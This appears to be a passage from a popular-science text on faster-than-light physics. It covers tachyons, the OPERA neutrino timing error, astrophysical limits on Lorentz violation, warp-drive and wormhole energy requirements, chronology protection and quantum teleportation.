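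Three physicists at the University of Rochester had proposed similar particles in 1962. According to Ehrlich's *The Tachyon Nexus* (2020), their article appeared in a teaching journal because a research journal had found it too speculative. Interest grew after Feinberg's paper, and *Tachyons Before Tachyons* (2025) counts 44 papers with "tachyon" or a variant in the title in 1978, the peak year.

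A tachyon, a hypothetical particle that always moves faster than light, would have an energy of mc²/√(v²/c² − 1), which falls as it speeds up and grows without limit as it slows towards the speed of light. It could never cross that speed, but it would not need to if a collision created it already moving faster.

The Rochester physicists also had an answer to the paradox. When one observer sees a tachyon travel backwards in time, the equations give it negative energy. The physicists proposed describing it instead as a positive-energy tachyon moving forwards in time in the opposite direction, so one observer sees the tachyon emitted where another sees it absorbed. Feinberg concluded that a receiver built to catch tachyons from the future would appear to emit them at random. Nobody could then fully control the emission or absorption of tachyons, so they could not carry reliable signals, and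 Blish's communicator would not work.

*A Consistent Theory of Tachyons with Interesting Physics for Neutrinos* (2022) still defends this approach, arguing that "send" and "receive" have a fixed meaning only for ordinary particles and light. But if a stream of tachyons spelled out a sentence, relabelling the particles would not change who wrote it. The proposal therefore avoids the paradox only if nobody can use tachyons to write a message.

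Feinberg's theory gave tachyons an imaginary mass, meaning that the square of the mass is negative. Modern physics interprets this differently. In quantum field theory, a particle is a ripple in a field, and the square of its mass describes how the field's energy changes as the field moves away from zero. If the square is negative, the energy falls in every direction, as it would from the top of a hill. *Looking for a Theory of Faster-Than-Light Particles* (2014) sets out the usual conclusion that free tachyons cannot exist there, because any small disturbance grows until the field settles in a valley. In the valley the square is positive, so the ripples have an ordinary mass and travel slower than light. In the standard theory, the Higgs field settled in this way in the early universe.

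A tachyon field cannot carry a message faster than light, even before it settles into a stable state. Its waves obey ω² = c²k² − μ², where ω is the angular frequency, c is the speed of light, k is 2π divided by the wavelength, and μ measures how sharply the field's potential energy curves at its unstable starting point. When ck is less than μ, ω is imaginary, so long waves grow in place instead of travelling. The peak of a group of shorter waves can move faster than c, but a new signal begins with a sharp front, which depends on the very shortest waves. μ has almost no effect on these waves, so the front moves at exactly c.

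Ehrlich, who has long been sympathetic to the idea of tachyons, considers their existence unsettled because failed searches cannot rule them out. In January 2020 he expected "one very big surprise" about them within a year or two, but no confirmed discovery followed.

### The OPERA neutrinos

The best-known claim of a faster-than-light particle came from OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. It recorded neutrinos that had travelled through rock from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, 730 kilometres away, a distance light would cover in 2.4 milliseconds. In September 2011 CERN announced that, in more than 15,000 recorded events, the neutrinos appeared to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The OPERA team invited other physicists to find the mistake. Light travels 18 metres in 60 nanoseconds, and the team knew the length of the route to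 within 20 centimetres.

One suspected source of error was the length of the proton pulses that produced the neutrinos. Each pulse lasted 10.5 microseconds, so nobody knew exactly when any single neutrino had set out. CERN then sent pulses only three nanoseconds long, and about 20 neutrinos arrived as early as before.

Theorists had other objections. Teitel (2011), in *Slower than Light Neutrinos*, reports that Ramanath Cowsik questioned whether the particle decays that produce the beam could create such fast neutrinos while conserving energy and momentum. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that faster-than-light neutrinos would quickly lose energy by creating pairs of electrons and positrons. At the claimed speed, these losses would begin at about 150 million electronvolts, according to the formula in Carmona, Cortés and Reyes (2025), *Superluminal constraints from ultra-high-energy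 neutrino events*. OPERA's neutrinos were well above that threshold, with an average energy of 17 billion electronvolts.

The cause was a badly connected optical cable. An 8.3-kilometre fibre carried time signals from a satellite receiver on the surface to the detector's master clock. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011, later corrected) reports that in December 2011 the team measured a delay 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. The loose connection let too little light through, so the electronics took longer to register each time signal. The clock therefore ran late, which made the neutrinos look early. A second fault, an oscillator running slightly fast, had partly hidden the first.

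Physicists dated the fault using cosmic-ray muons that crossed both OPERA and LVD, a neighbouring detector about 160 metres away. The time difference between the two detectors jumped around August 2008 and returned to normal in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the fibre. All the data behind the faster-than-light claim were collected between those dates.

After both corrections, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of about 8, which is consistent with light speed. In June 2012 CERN reported that four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, agreed that the neutrinos' speed was consistent with that of light.

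### Tests over astronomical distances

A supernova had already provided a much more sensitive test. In February 1987, detectors on Earth caught neutrinos from a star that had exploded about 168,000 light-years away. They arrived roughly three hours before its light, because the shock wave takes hours to reach the star's surface and brighten it. Three hours in 168,000 years is two parts in a billion, which Adam and colleagues quote as the limit on any difference from light speed. At OPERA's claimed speed, the neutrinos would have arrived about four years early. But the supernova's neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so the comparison could not rule out an effect that grows with energy.

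Far more energetic neutrinos have since narrowed that gap. In 2023 KM3NeT, a detector in the Mediterranean, recorded one with an energy of about 220 million billion electronvolts. *KM3NeT Constraint on Lorentz-Violating Superluminal Neutrino Velocity* (Adriani, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test for faster-than-light motion. By Carmona and colleagues' decay formula, a neutrino with that energy moving one part in 10²¹ faster than light would typically travel only about a thousand light-years before decaying. The detected neutrino's source is unknown, but if it came from outside our Galaxy, it travelled much further. *Underwater neutrino detector sets new limits on Einstein's special relativity* (Dumé, 2026) reports that the collaboration still finds no violation of Lorentz invariance.

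Astronomers use gamma-ray bursts to test whether the speed of light depends on its energy. LHAASO, an observatory in Sichuan, China, recorded more than 64,000 high-energy photons (particles of light) from an exceptionally bright burst in October 2022. In *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A* (2024), Cao, Aharonian and colleagues looked for a lag between photons of different energies. If the change in speed is proportional to energy, their limit means that the speed of a photon of a trillion electronvolts differs from c by less than one part in 10¹⁷, or about half a second over a journey of some two billion years. In *Lorentz Invariance Violation Limits from GRB 221009A* (2023), Piran and Ofengeim obtained a similar limit for the case in which higher-energy photons travel faster.

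These results depend on assumptions about when the burst emits its photons, since high-energy ones may leave earlier or later than the rest. *Hierarchical Test of Lorentz Invariance with Gamma-Ray Burst Spectral-Lag Measurements* (2025) allows for such lags in 32 bursts and obtains a limit nearly 3,000 times weaker, with no significant evidence of a violation of Lorentz invariance. *Lorentz-Invariance Violation with neutrinos from gamma-ray bursts* (2026) finds a preferred value for an effect in neutrinos, but that value comes mainly from neutrinos slower than light.

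The newest limit avoids the timing problem. *Constraints on Lorentz Invariance Violation from PeV Gamma Rays of Cygnus X-3* (Cao, Aharonian and colleagues, November 2026) reports photons of up to 3.7 million billion electronvolts from a double star about 29,000 light-years away. Faster-than-light photons of such energy would decay into electrons and positrons or split into lower-energy photons, so the spectrum would end abruptly, but the observed spectrum has no such cut-off. If a photon's excess speed grows with the square of its energy, the most energetic of these photons can exceed the standard speed of light by at most about one part in 10²¹.

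Gravitational waves, which are ripples in spacetime, obey the same limit. *The Speed of Gravity and the Fate of Dark Energy* (2025) recounts that on 17 August 2017 detectors registered waves from two neutron stars colliding in a galaxy 40 megaparsecs (130 million light-years) away, and gamma rays 1.7 seconds later. According to *Propagation effects of Lorentz violation in gravitational waves* (2026), these observations show that the waves travel at most seven parts in 10¹⁶ faster than light or three parts in 10¹⁵ slower. Nobody knows exactly how long after the collision the gamma rays were emitted. *Multi-messenger Gravitational Lensing* (2025) suggests removing this uncertainty by using events that a galaxy along the route has split into several images. The delay at the source is the same for every image, so it cancels out when astronomers compare them.

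### Shadows, pulses and distant galaxies

Some things move faster than light without breaking the rule. If a laser pointed at the Moon turns at one radian (57 degrees) a second, its spot crosses the surface at about 384,000 kilometres a second. Each point is lit by different photons that came straight from the laser, so no photon travels sideways. An astronaut at one edge of the Moon could not send a message to the other edge by altering the spot. A shadow behaves the same way.

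A wave pulse can also seem to travel faster than it does. *Scientists Have Found a Way That Energy Could Outpace The Speed of Light* (Starr, 2026) describes work on sound in water, where waves that have taken two different paths interfere and their combined energy peaks sooner than expected. The interference changes the shape of the pulse, so the peak only appears to have travelled faster. Measurements on entangled quantum particles can match instantly at any distance, but nobody can choose the outcomes, so the matches can't be used to send a message.

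Distant galaxies recede from us because the space in between is expanding. Their distance grows by about 70 kilometres a second for every megaparsec (3.3 million light-years) between us, so galaxies more than roughly 14 billion light-years away recede faster than light. Shoshany stresses that each galaxy still moves slower than light relative to its neighbours, and none overtakes a light beam passing through the same region.

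## Could a warp drive or a wormhole get round the light limit?

The light limit comes from special relativity, which describes flat spacetime. In general relativity, matter and energy curve spacetime, and gravity is the effect of that curvature. The limit still holds within any one region, but general relativity does not restrict how fast the distance between two separate regions can change, and the distance between us and the most distant galaxies grows faster than light travels. A warp drive would use this lack of restriction to carry a ship along in a bubble of curved spacetime. A wormhole would be a tunnel between two distant places.

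Einstein's equations relate the curvature of spacetime to the matter in it. Physicists usually start with matter, such as a star, and calculate the curvature. Designers of warp drives and wormholes instead start with the curvature they want and calculate what matter would produce it. This calculation gives an answer for almost any smooth geometry, but the matter required may not exist.

### Alcubierre's warp drive

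The physicist Miguel Alcubierre worked backwards in this way in *The warp drive* (1994). He took the idea from inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion that many cosmologists think occurred in the early universe. If expanding space can carry two objects apart faster than light, then space that contracts in front of a ship and expands behind it could carry the ship to a star. His metric, the formula for the separation ds between two nearby events, is

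ds² = −c²dt² + (dx − v_s f(r_s) dt)² + dy² + dz²

In this formula, t is the time on clocks far from the ship, x is the position along the direction of travel, and y and z are the sideways positions. The bubble's centre moves at speed v_s, which can have any value, and r_s is the distance from that centre. The shape function f equals 1 around the ship and falls across the bubble's wall to 0 far away. Spacetime is flat wherever f is constant, so all the curvature lies in the wall.

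At the centre, f is 1 and the ship moves at v_s, so dx equals v_s dt and the bracket is zero. That leaves ds² = −c²dt², so the ship's clock runs at the same rate as clocks on Earth, whatever the ship's speed. The ship is also in free fall, so the crew feels no acceleration. A light beam sent forwards from the ship travels at v_s + c as measured from outside, so it still outruns the ship.

If the bubble accelerates steadily to the halfway point and then slows at the same rate, a journey of distance D with acceleration a takes 2√(D/a). To reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, roughly 4.2 light-years away, in a tenth of a year, the bubble would have to accelerate at about 1,600 g and reach 84 times the speed of light. The crew would be weightless. The contraction and expansion are not essential. In 2002 José Natário published a version in which the bubble slides along without changing any volume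 of space.

### Where the negative energy comes from

Einstein's equations give the energy density in Alcubierre's bubble, as measured by someone floating freely through it:

−(c²v_s²/32πG) × (ρ²/r_s²) × (df/dr_s)²

G is the gravitational constant, ρ is the distance from the line of travel, and df/dr_s is the steepness of the bubble wall. The formula has a minus sign and every variable in it is squared, so the density can never be positive. It is zero inside and outside the bubble, and directly ahead of and behind the ship. Most of the negative energy forms a ring around the ship's middle.

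The energy density is negative because layers of space near the ship move forwards faster than layers further out. In the formula for this density, the stretching along the direction of travel cancels, leaving only the sideways variation in speed, with a minus sign. For a wall one metre thick moving at the speed of light, the density at the waist is about −1.2 × 10⁴² joules per cubic metre, equivalent to minus two Earth masses per cubic metre.

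### Energy conditions and the Casimir effect

Physicists use rules called energy conditions to define what counts as reasonable matter. For most kinds of matter, these rules involve only the energy density ε, measured at rest relative to the matter, and the pressure p in each of three perpendicular directions.

| Condition | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Null | ε + p ≥ 0 in each direction | No light ray meets negative energy |
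| Weak | The null rule, and ε ≥ 0 | Nobody travelling slower than light measures negative energy |
| Dominant | ε is at least as large as any pressure or tension | The weak condition holds, and energy never flows faster than light |
| Strong | The null rule, and ε plus all three pressures ≥ 0 | The matter's gravity attracts |

Matter that breaks the null condition breaks all four. The conditions are assumptions about matter, and physicists have not derived them from any deeper law. The strong condition fails for a positive cosmological constant, the simplest explanation for the accelerating expansion of the universe (Le 2026, *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes*).

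Energy density also depends on the observer's motion, and much of the recent argument about warp drives is about this. If a material has energy density ε at rest and pressure p along some direction, an observer moving through it at speed v in that direction measures an energy density of (ε + pv²/c²)/(1 − v²/c²). Tension counts as negative pressure. If a material's tension were twice its energy density, an observer at rest relative to it would measure a positive energy density, but one moving faster than 0.71 c along the direction of the tension would measure a negative one.

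Quantum fields can break the weak energy condition. In the Casimir effect, two uncharged metal plates restrict the fluctuations of the electromagnetic field between them, which leaves the gap with less energy than empty space. *Superluminal travel requires negative energies* (Olum, 1998) gives the energy density as −π²/720d⁴ in natural units, where d is the gap. For ideal plates 100 nanometres apart, that is about −4.3 joules per cubic metre, and the plates attract each other with a pressure of 13 pascals, roughly an eight-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. Steve Lamoreaux measured the attraction with good precision in 1997. Physicists infer the negative energy from the theory that predicts this attraction, rather than measuring the energy directly.

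The warp bubble with the one-metre wall would need a density nearly 3 × 10⁴¹ times as large. The Casimir effect also does not produce an object with negative total mass. The energy in one square metre of that gap is equivalent to about −5 × 10⁻²⁴ kilograms, while a square metre of gold film 100 nanometres thick weighs about two grams.

### How much negative energy a bubble needs

Quantum theory also limits how long negative energy can last. Lawrence Ford and Thomas Roman derived *quantum inequalities*, which limit the density of negative energy an observer can encounter for a given duration. The maximum density falls with the fourth power of the duration, so doubling the duration cuts the maximum to a sixteenth.

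Pfenning and Ford applied this limit to Alcubierre's bubble in *The unphysical nature of "Warp Drive"* (1997). A wall of thickness Δ needs a negative energy density proportional to 1/Δ², while the limit permits densities proportional to 1/Δ⁴, so the wall must be very thin for the permitted density to exceed the required one. They calculated a maximum thickness of about 100 Planck lengths multiplied by the bubble's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. A Planck length is 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale at which physicists expect general relativity to fail. The factor of 100 depends on how brief a time must be for spacetime to look flat, but a more generous choice would still leave the wall far thinner than an atom.

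The total energy is proportional to v_s²R²/Δ, where v_s is the bubble's speed, R is its radius and Δ is the thickness of its wall, so a thinner wall needs more negative energy. A bubble 100 metres in radius moving at the speed of light would need −6.2 × 10⁶² kilograms, about ten billion times the mass of the visible universe. A slower bubble needs a thinner wall, so at one per cent of light speed the total is only a hundred times smaller. If someone found a way round the quantum inequality and built a wall one metre thick, the same formula would give about half the mass of the Sun (Pfenning and Ford quote a quarter).

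In *A 'warp drive' with more reasonable total energy requirements* (1999), Van Den Broeck reduced the total energy by changing the bubble's shape. The energy depends on the bubble's outer surface, and in curved space a small surface can enclose a large volume, like a bottle with a very narrow neck. From outside, the bubble has a radius of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, a few times that of a proton, but the pocket inside is 200 metres across. It needs about one solar mass of negative energy and two and a half of positive energy, and it satisfies the quantum inequality. But the density in the neck reaches −6.6 × 10⁹³ kilograms per cubic metre, and spacetime there curves over a distance of about ten Planck lengths. Van Den Broeck presented the design as a proof of principle and did not call it realistic.

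### Steering the bubble and surviving in it

Even with unlimited negative energy, a crew could not operate the drive. Everett and Roman's *A Superluminal Subway* (1997) explains the problem, which Serguei Krasnikov had found. A light beam sent forwards through the bubble travels at v_s f + c, where v_s is the bubble's speed and f falls from 1 at the ship to 0 outside the bubble. If the bubble moves at 2 c, the beam leaves the ship at 3 c and slows as f falls. Where f is one half, the beam moves at 2 c, the same speed as the bubble, and gets no closer to the front. No signal from the ship can reach the outer front wall, so the crew cannot create the bubble, steer it or switch it off.

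Somebody else would have to prepare the route in advance, and Everett and Roman compare the crew to a passenger hoping to catch a passing trolley car. The preparations could spread no faster than light, so a warp drive could not bring the first visitors to a star any sooner than a light signal sent when the project began. Van Den Broeck mentions a related defect, that some of the energy in the wall of Alcubierre's bubble would itself have to move faster than light. The builder would therefore already need faster-than-light matter to make the ship.

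Krasnikov proposed a tube instead of a bubble. A ship flies to a star at just under the speed of light and alters spacetime along its path. The outward trip is no shorter than before, but the ship can return through the altered region and reach Earth arbitrarily soon after it set out, by Earth's clocks. Everett and Roman found that the tube, too, would need extremely thin layers of negative energy.

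Radiation is a further problem. Finazzi, Liberati and Barceló (2009), in *Semiclassical instability of dynamical warp drives*, calculated how quantum fields would behave as a bubble formed and passed the speed of light. To those inside, the rear wall would then act like the horizon of a black hole, and the front wall like that of a white hole, which is a black hole reversed in time. The rear horizon would emit Hawking radiation, the heat that Stephen Hawking predicted black holes would give off. The thinner the wall, the hotter the radiation. With a wall thin enough to meet Pfenning and Ford's limit, the temperature in the bubble would be around 10³⁰ degrees, while a wall one metre thick would give 0.003 degrees above absolute zero.

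A thick wall keeps the crew cool, but the bubble is still unstable because energy accumulates at the front wall and grows exponentially. The timescale for this growth is the wall's thickness divided by the speed of light, or about three billionths of a second for a one-metre wall. Extending it to one second would require a wall 300,000 kilometres thick. Below light speed, neither the heating nor the energy build-up occurs, because no horizons form.

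Finazzi and colleagues worked with only one dimension of space. Barceló, Boyanov and colleagues (2022), in *Warp Drive Aerodynamics*, added a second and reached a more favourable result. With two dimensions, light rays accumulate at a single point on the bubble's nose and nearby rays slide off to the side, so the total energy there is probably finite. A more streamlined bubble would disperse it further. The full quantum calculation was too difficult, so they estimated this from the paths of light rays. Whether a bubble would be stable therefore remains open.

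### Olum's theorem

Olum set out to prove that every faster-than-light shortcut needs negative energy. Olum first had to define such a shortcut, because a badly chosen coordinate system can make an ordinary journey look faster than light. In one example, spacetime is flat and a star is moving towards a traveller, but the coordinates give the star a fixed position, so the traveller seems to reach it sooner than light could. Olum's definition requires a path along which a signal arrives before any signal sent along a neighbouring path.

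The proof follows a bundle of light rays that start out parallel. The gravity of ordinary matter bends neighbouring rays towards each other. But for the central ray to arrive first, its neighbours must not be converging when they reach the destination, so something along the way must have pushed them apart. That requires negative energy. The proof assumes that the central ray meets at least some matter or tidal force. Le reports that Shoshany and Snodgrass argue this assumption fails for a wide class of warp drives, including those of Alcubierre and Van Den Broeck. Direct calculation shows that those two designs need negative energy anyway.

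Olum left open the possibility of faster-than-light travel because quantum fields can have negative energy. Light crossing the gap between two Casimir plates meets the definition of a shortcut, because it arrives slightly before light on neighbouring paths. But the calculation leaves out the mass of the plates, and a ray that avoided them entirely might arrive even earlier.

### The claims of positive-energy drives

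In 2021 several physicists claimed that a warp drive could work without negative energy. Erik Lentz described a faster-than-light bubble made of electrically charged gas and electromagnetic fields. Fell and Heisenberg's *Positive Energy Warp Drive from Hidden Geometric Structures* also presented faster-than-light bubbles with positive energy.

Bobrick and Martire made a more modest claim in *Introducing Physical Warp Drives* (2021), although the press often reported it alongside the others. Their positive-energy drives travel slower than light, and their faster-than-light ones still need negative energy. They argue that any warp drive is a shell of material that coasts at constant speed, so it needs an engine like any other vehicle. In the positive-energy version, the shell's gravity makes time pass more slowly for the passengers. Fuchs and colleagues develop this approach in *Constant Velocity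 Physical Warp Drive Solution* (2024), with a shell of positive-energy matter moving at a constant speed slower than light.

In *Generic warp drives violate the null energy condition* (2021), Santiago, Schuster and Visser objected that these authors had checked the energy density only for observers who float freely through the bubble, whereas the weak energy condition applies to every observer, including fast ones. Le has since found that in a bubble José Rodal designed to have mostly positive energy, floating observers miss about 73 per cent of the sampled places in the wall where some other observer would measure negative energy. Le also calculated strict bounds for the bubbles of Alcubierre, Natário, Van Den Broeck and Rodal, and found that the null energy condition fails in the walls of all four.

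Santiago and colleagues also gave a general proof. They considered a cloud of dust floating at rest in the path of the bubble. If the null condition holds, the rate at which the cloud expands can never increase, and any distortion of the cloud reduces that rate. The rate is zero before the bubble arrives and must return to zero once the bubble has gone, so it must stay at zero throughout. The cloud is then never distorted, which would mean that no bubble passed. The proof applies above and below light speed to designs in which space is flat at each instant and floating clocks keep pace with distant ones. Nearly all published warp drives belong to this class, but a shell with strong gravity of its own can fall outside it.

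They also found specific mistakes. Lentz had solved only some of Einstein's equations and left out part of the stress in the material. One of Fell and Heisenberg's examples had a break in its geometry, and in another, space flowed directly towards or away from the centre, so the bubble did not move. Bobrick and Martire's example was a shell of fluid with no pressure at either edge. Such a shell cannot hold itself up against its own gravity, and the only solution is one with no shell. A solid shell, which can push harder sideways than outwards, would avoid that particular objection.

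Lentz repeated the claim in *Hyper-Fast Positive Energy Warp Drives* (2022). The contradiction with the proof remained until Celmaster and Rubin recalculated the energy of Lentz's bubble in *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives* (2025). They had to reconstruct the bubble's source from a picture because Lentz had not published a formula for it. They found regions of negative energy even for floating observers, the only ones Lentz had considered. The function Lentz used to define the bubble does not solve the equation it was supposed to solve, and one term in the energy calculation has the wrong sign. Celmaster and Rubin then built a corrected version that obeys the equation almost everywhere and another with a differently shaped source, but both still contain negative energy.

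*The Warp Drive* (dos Santos Pereira, 2025), a recent thesis, offers a different argument that matter with positive energy density could support a warp drive. It combines Alcubierre's metric with various kinds of fluid. When the source is dust, every solution is empty space. With a perfect fluid, the density can be positive only if the shape function involves the square root of −1. This is because the density in Alcubierre's formula is minus a square, which is positive only when the number squared is imaginary, and no real spacetime has an imaginary shape. The thesis also claims positive density for fluids with unequal pressures, but changing the fluid does not change the energy density that the metric requires.

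Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron (2026) give the most extensive criticism in *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes*, which lists 37 errors in the literature, including minor ones by Santiago and colleagues. They argue that warp drives face more basic difficulties than negative energy. A proposal should also show that conditions at one moment determine what happens later, that spacetime becomes ordinary far from the bubble, and that its total mass, as measured from far away, is well defined. They also object to choosing a geometry first and then calculating what matter it would require. Le, who uses that method, agrees that it does not show that a real substance could have the required properties or would hold the bubble's shape over time.

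These objections also affect the slower-than-light drives. Le reports that Barzegar and colleagues question whether the matter that Fuchs and colleagues assume is consistent with their geometry. Barzegar and colleagues also complain that supporters of physical warp drives, including Fuchs and colleagues, have ignored some valid criticisms from 2021. It is therefore still disputed whether a positive-energy drive can exist below light speed, while the known claims of a faster-than-light one have failed.

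### Wormholes

Ludwig Flamm described a tunnel-like geometry in 1916, and Einstein and Nathan Rosen proposed a similar bridge in 1935 as a model of an elementary particle. Such a bridge closes before anything can cross it. The astronomer Carl Sagan later asked Kip Thorne for a plausible way to cross the Galaxy in the novel *Contact*, and in 1988 Thorne and Michael Morris set out what a wormhole would need for people to travel through it.

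Their wormhole has a narrowest point, the throat, and widens on both sides. Light rays that converge on the way in must spread out on the way out, which the gravity of ordinary matter cannot make them do. The material at the throat must be under a tension of c⁴/(8πGr²), where r is the throat's radius. For a radius of one metre, that is about 5 × 10⁴² pascals. Because the tunnel widens, this tension must also exceed the material's energy density, and that violates the null condition. In steel, by contrast, the energy density, mostly the mc² of its atoms, is many millions of times larger than any tension it can bear.

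The quantum inequalities restrict wormholes much as they restrict warp bubbles. Pfenning and Ford report an earlier result that a static wormhole must either be a few Planck lengths across or confine its negative energy to an extremely thin band around the throat.

In 2020, Juan Maldacena and Alexey Milekhin described a wormhole that a person could survive travelling through. It joins two magnetically charged black holes. Particles circulate along the magnetic field lines, through the tunnel and back through the space outside, which produces negative energy in the same way as Casimir's plates. A traveller could cross the Galaxy in less than a second by their own clock, but tens of thousands of years would pass outside. Light travelling between the two mouths through ordinary space would arrive first, so the wormhole would not allow faster-than-light travel. It also depends on an extra dimension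 of space, for which there is no evidence.

Maldacena and Milekhin's wormhole design fits a weaker energy condition, which applies to the total energy along a whole light ray and so allows negative energy in places. Many physicists suspect that quantum fields always obey this condition along the fastest routes through spacetime. If they do, wormholes like this one may exist, but wormholes that provide shortcuts cannot.

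### Turning a shortcut into a time machine

In flat spacetime, a faster-than-light signal can bring a reply back before the question was sent, and shortcuts through curved spacetime lead to the same problem. Alcubierre's single bubble does not allow travel into the past, although he suspected that a similar design would. *Time, Closed Timelike Curves and Causality* credits Allen Everett with showing that a simple modification makes it possible, by the same reasoning that applies to tachyons. One bubble travels out faster than light as measured from Earth, and another returns faster than light as measured by someone moving relative to Earth. Celmaster and Rubin report a proof by Shoshany that extends this result to a large category of warp drives, including Lentz's.

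Krasnikov's tubes make the steps easier to follow. Suppose a ship leaves Earth in year 0 and travels at almost the speed of light to a star ten light-years away, building a tube as it goes. It arrives in year 10 and builds a second, separate tube on its journey home, which ends in year 20. A traveller on Earth can then enter the homeward tube in year 20 and ride it in reverse, reaching the star in year 10. They then ride the outward tube in reverse and reach Earth just after year 0. *Closed timelike curves and causality violation* (2010) gives the same construction. The traveller can meet the ship's crew soon after departure, but cannot go back to a time before the crew began building.

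A single wormhole could allow travel into the past. If both of its mouths start on Earth and a ship carries one away at 0.8 c and brings it back, ten years pass on Earth but only six at the travelling mouth. The tunnel stays short, and clocks at the two mouths still agree when compared through it. When the travelling mouth returns, its clock reads year 6, so someone who enters it then comes out of the other mouth in Earth's year 6, four years before they went in.

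Physicists call a path that returns to its own past a closed timelike curve. In 1992 Hawking proposed that the laws of physics prevent such curves from forming, an idea he called the chronology protection conjecture. He proved that creating them within a limited region would violate the weak energy condition. He also argued that quantum fluctuations would destroy a time machine as it formed. Just before travel into the past becomes possible, radiation can go through the shortcut and return to almost the same moment, adding to itself on every pass, like feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker.

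The conjecture remains unproven. In some models the energy of the fluctuations stays small. In 1997 Bernard Kay, Marek Radzikowski and Robert Wald also showed that the usual way of combining quantum fields with curved spacetime breaks down at the boundary where time travel would begin. A proof will probably require a quantum theory of gravity. Most physicists expect some form of the conjecture to be true, and nobody has found a physically realistic way to build a time machine.

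### Where they belong

Faster-than-light warp drives and shortcut wormholes both need undiscovered physics, because they depend on negative energy in amounts and arrangements that nobody has found in nature or knows how to make. A proof of chronology protection would probably mean that known physics rules them out, unless some law also prevented travellers from combining shortcuts into a loop. If the mathematics of a slower-than-light drive with positive energy holds up against current criticism, physics would allow the drive, but it would be impractical because it would be an enormously heavy shell that still needed a rocket to push it.

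## Can a person or an object be teleported?

People use "teleportation" for three different processes. In fiction, a body usually vanishes from one place and appears in another without crossing the space between. A machine might instead scan a body, send the description and build a copy from atoms at the destination. Quantum teleportation, which physicists first carried out in 1997, transfers the state of one particle to a distant particle without moving any matter.

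An instant jump would contradict known physics, even if total energy stayed constant as measured on the ground. Suppose a traveller vanishes from London and appears in Sydney at the same moment, according to clocks on the ground. Simultaneity depends on the observer's motion, so for the crew of a spaceship passing in one direction, the traveller reaches Sydney before leaving London and is briefly in both cities. For a crew passing the other way, the traveller leaves London before reaching Sydney and is briefly nowhere. Both crews would measure a change in total energy. Energy can stay constant for all observers only if it moves continuously from place to place. A wormhole would provide a continuous route, if anyone could build one.

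### Teleporting one quantum bit

A quantum bit, or qubit, is a system that can be in either of two basic states or in a combination of them. A photon's polarisation, the direction in which its electric field vibrates, is an example. The photon's general state is aH + bV, where H is horizontal, V is vertical, and a and b are complex numbers with |a|² + |b|² = 1. A measurement gives H with probability |a|² or V with probability |b|², and leaves the photon in the state measured. A sender with a single photon therefore cannot find out a and b and send them to somebody else. *Photonic Entanglement for Fundamental Tests and Quantum Communication* remarks that teleportation would be "nothing remarkable" in classical physics, where a sender could measure everything.

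Charles Bennett and five colleagues published a way round this in 1993. *Quantum Teleportation toward the Quantum Internet* (Ma, Fan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics. Photon 1 carries the unknown state aH + bV, where H is horizontal polarisation and V is vertical. Before the transfer begins, the sender and receiver share an entangled pair, with photon 2 at the sender's end and photon 3 at the receiver's. Entanglement means that the pair has a definite joint state although neither photon has a definite state of its own. The joint state is HV − VH, leaving out a constant factor, where HV means that photon 2 is horizontal and photon 3 vertical. If the sender and receiver measure polarisation in the same direction, they always get opposite results, whichever direction they choose.

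The sender now measures photons 1 and 2 together, in a way that shows how their polarisations are related but not what either polarisation is. The measurement has four equally likely results. One is HV − VH, which means photons 1 and 2 are opposite in every direction. Photons 2 and 3 were also opposite in every direction, so photon 3 now has exactly the state that photon 1 had. The other three results leave photon 3 in an altered version of that state. The sender needs only two ordinary bits to tell the receiver which result occurred, and so which correction to make.

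| Sender's result | Message | Receiver's photon | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HV − VH | 00 | aH + bV | None |
| HV + VH | 01 | aH − bV | Reverse the sign of V |
| HH − VV | 10 | bH + aV | Swap H and V |
| HH + VV | 11 | −bH + aV | Swap H and V, then reverse the sign of V |

The corrections do not depend on a and b, so neither party needs to know them. Writing out a and b exactly could take infinitely many digits, but the message is only two bits long because it does not describe the state.

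### Why the original is lost and no signal outruns light

The joint measurement entangles photon 1 with photon 2, so photon 1 no longer has the state it started with. No other method could preserve the original, because the *no-cloning theorem* rules out a machine that copies an unknown quantum state. Suppose such a machine turns H into HH and V into VV. Quantum theory is linear, which means a process acts on each part of a combination separately, so the machine must turn aH + bV into aHH + bVV. But two true copies would have the joint state (aH + bV)(aH + bV), which equals a²HH + abHV + abVH + b²VV. These expressions agree only if a or b is zero, so the machine can't copy any state that combines H and V.

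Photon 3 changes at the moment of the joint measurement, however far away it is, but the receiver cannot detect the change. Before the message arrives, photon 3 is equally likely to be in any of the four states in the table. The probabilities of finding it horizontal in those states are |a|², |a|², |b|² and |b|², which average to one half whatever a and b are. The same is true for every other direction of polarisation. The receiver would get the same odds if the sender had done nothing. This is an example of the *no-signalling theorem*, under which nothing anyone does to one half of an entangled pair alters the odds for measurements on the other half. To recover the original state, the receiver needs the two bits in the message, which travel no faster than light.

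The two theorems are connected. In the early 1980s the physicist Nick Herbert proposed a faster-than-light telegraph in which the receiver would make many copies of an entangled photon and test them to find out which measurement the sender had chosen. The telegraph would have worked if such copying were possible.

The receiver must also have photon 3 from the start, and somebody has to deliver it or its partner by ordinary means. The receiving system can be of a different kind from the original. In *Optomechanical quantum teleportation (2021)*, physicists transferred a photon's polarisation state, but not the photon itself, to the vibrations of two tiny silicon beams on separate chips, 20 centimetres apart in a refrigerator. The name "teleportation" is still reasonable, because all particles of one kind are identical. An electron that receives another electron's complete state is indistinguishable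 from the original in every test.

### From a laboratory bench to a satellite

Physicists score a teleportation experiment by its fidelity, the probability that the received particle would pass a test for the intended state. A perfect transfer scores 1 and a random photon averages 0.5. If the sender just measured the photon and told the receiver to prepare a matching one, the fidelity would average at most 2/3, so an experiment has to exceed 2/3 to show that entanglement contributed.

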